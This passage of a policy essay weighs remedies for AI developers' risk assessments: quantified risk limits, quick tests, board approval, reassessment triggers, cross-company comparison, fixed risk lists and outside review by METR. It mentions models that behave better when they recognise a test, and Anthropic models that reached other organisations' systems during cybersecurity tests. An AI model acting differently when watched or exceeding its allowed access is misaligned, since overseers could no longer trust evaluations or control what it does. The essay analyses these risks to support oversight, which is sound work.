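However, a long explanation can still be too vague to check. Anthropic's August report is 186 pages long, and Cotra thinks that developers' claims about losing control of AI are generally too imprecise to verify or disprove. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) suggests that companies put a number on the risk they are willing to accept, such as a maximum yearly chance of a given amount of damage. A developer might write that it accepts a 0.1% yearly chance of contributing to an attack that kills 50 people. The underlying estimates would be rough, but critics could at least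 dispute them and the limit.

### Some analysis before any exclusion

The PRA expects insurers to do some scenario analysis before they decide whether climate risk is material. The equivalent for an AI company would be to run a quick test for each plausible danger before leaving that danger off its list. For instance, Anthropic could run a few simple tests of how much its models speed up weapons research, instead of testing only how much they speed up AI research for now.

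Quick tests would catch dangers that a company had overlooked or assumed were small, but they would be less useful against dangers that a model can hide. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, whereas a flood does not change because an insurer is measuring it. Tests can also become too easy. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) states that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had "saturated", meaning they could no longer distinguish strong models from even stronger ones.

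A short test takes far less work than a full evaluation, but a company would have to run one for every item on a long list. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes going further by assessing risks before large training runs begin. It argues that this would add little work because companies already plan these runs carefully. That may be true of the paperwork, but a company can't test a model before training it, so it would have to predict the model's abilities from those of earlier models.

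The Commission could enforce this remedy better than most others, because it can test a model itself. If its experts found a serious danger with a week of simple tests, the developer would find it hard to defend having run no such tests.

### Board approval

A board that had to approve every exclusion would mainly catch decisions that executives made hastily or without telling the directors. It would probably not notice a badly designed test, because directors depend on managers for their information. Few would have spotted the missing survey answer.

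Boards are also a weaker check at AI companies than at insurers. An insurer's directors want to protect its capital, and the ORSA assesses risks to that capital. In the example of the €50 billion developer, directors who considered only the owners' interests would reject the €100 million safeguard. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust might give more weight to the public's interests, but it normally learns of risk decisions only after they are made.

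Advance approval would take some of the directors' time and might delay a release by a few days. California's attorney general could enforce the requirement if the company had promised it in its published framework, but the company could leave that promise out.

### Triggers for reassessment

Triggers should work better for AI than for climate risk because AI changes faster. Suppose a company's models score 40% on a test of dangerous abilities, the score rises by 3 percentage points a month and the threshold is 60%. If the company tests every six months, it will see 58% and then 76%. By the time it finds out, its models will have been above the threshold for about five months. If any score above 50% triggers monthly tests, the company will find out within a month of crossing the threshold.

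The company would pay for frequent tests only when its models were close to the threshold. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes a stricter version in which faster growth in capability automatically triggers stronger safeguards, much as riskier lending increases the capital a bank must hold. The company would have less room to argue about whether to respond.

A trigger works only if someone notices the event that should set it off. According to the blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed that a gap in one of its automated filters had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and revised its assessment of known chemical and biological weapons as a result. A rule requiring reassessment when a safeguard fails would not have prompted one during those months.

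Combining triggers with regular reviews is therefore better. In a June progress report, METR (2026) argued that periodic assessments of a whole company were much more promising for misalignment than the usual assessment of one model at its release. The Commission could require a new assessment after a serious incident, but it would first have to hear about the incident.

### Comparison across companies

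EIOPA's best evidence about the materiality screen came from comparing countries with similar exposures. A dozen AI developers are too few for a similar statistical comparison, and no two set their thresholds the same way.

On the other hand, two AI models are easier to compare than two insurers. A supervisor can give both models the same test, whereas two insurers cover different houses and may have good reasons for different results. If two models got similar scores but only one developer reported a dangerous level of ability, the supervisor would know which company to question. With so few developers, it could also study each one closely.

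METR has already tried something similar in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. All four took part voluntarily, so a company with something to hide could have declined. The Commission is better placed to compare companies, because signatories have to send it their reports and it can demand information from developers that did not sign. It would need enough skilled staff to run the tests and would have to keep each company's secrets from the others.

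Comparing developers' results would not reveal a mistake they had all made. If they all used tests that models could recognise as tests, for example, their results might agree and still be wrong.

### A fixed list of risks

A fixed list of risks is the most direct remedy when a company drops an entire type of risk. The Code of Practice has already led OpenAI to put manipulation back on a list of risks after dropping persuasion. A fixed list is also the easiest remedy to enforce, since the Commission can see at once whether one of the four risks is missing.

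Making a company take a listed risk seriously is much harder. OpenAI, for example, set no risk tiers for manipulation. The Commission would have to argue that the assessment was too thin, just as insurance supervisors argue with insurers over weak explanations.

A company must assess every listed risk, even when it has good reason to think a particular model poses no danger. This burden is modest with four risks but would grow with a longer list.

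### Outside review

METR's work shows that outside review can uncover problems a company has missed, sometimes before the reviewers start reading. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, it found a fourth incident, from January, in a set the scan had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

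Anthropic has since given METR more access. In October it began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team has, and Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis they publish, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

Gyges doubts that METR can be a real check on Anthropic. He argues that it has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has only the authority that Anthropic allows it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. His criticism of the comparison with bank supervisors is fair, because a bank cannot tell its supervisor to leave. But METR's record does not suggest that it simply approves what Anthropic writes, since it has published serious criticisms that the company could have blocked.

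Secrecy is a bigger problem for everyone else. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) includes METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential details that could help other developers move faster. This is a legitimate concern, especially if faster progress is itself part of the danger. But the redactions leave the public in much the same position as with ORSA reports, where outsiders must trust whoever has read the full document.

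The main drawbacks of outside review are staff time, delay and the risk of leaks. METR published its two reviews of the August report on 20 October and 5 November, more than three months after 15 July, the date they covered. The EU could make outside review harder to avoid. The Code already requires independent evaluators, except for "similarly safe" models, and the Commission can appoint its own experts if it doubts the result.

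### The case for discretion

Developers also have good reasons to want some freedom over which risks they assess. Suppose a company has 100 weeks of expert time to test a new model. If it can choose, it might spend 40 weeks on cyberattacks, where the model has improved most. If a regulator requires it to divide that time equally among 20 risks, it can spend only five weeks on cyberattacks and could miss the most important danger while testing for minor ones.

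Fixed lists also go out of date. The EU's list of four risks has no separate entry for automated AI research, although such research affects the risk of losing control. OpenAI and Anthropic, which chose the risks in their own frameworks, both track it.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei has defended the looser commitments in Anthropic's current policy as necessary for flexibility. Researchers still disagree about how to measure misalignment, so a law that required today's tests could force companies to keep using them after better ones appeared. Insurers made a similar argument when they warned against blindly copying EIOPA's methods.

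METR's reviews give this position some support. In its May, October and November reviews, METR criticised Anthropic's evidence but agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low or very low, so Anthropic may simply have been right. The reviews are weaker evidence about what would happen if an honest assessment threatened a major release, or about companies that have never given METR access.

The case for discretion is strongest where experts do not yet know the right method. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes problems that lack a scientific consensus from those where people agree on what to do but do it badly. Developers need freedom to try different tests for misalignment, because nobody has a reliable one, but they don't need the same freedom to omit their reasons for dropping a risk or to count a missing survey answer as a "no".
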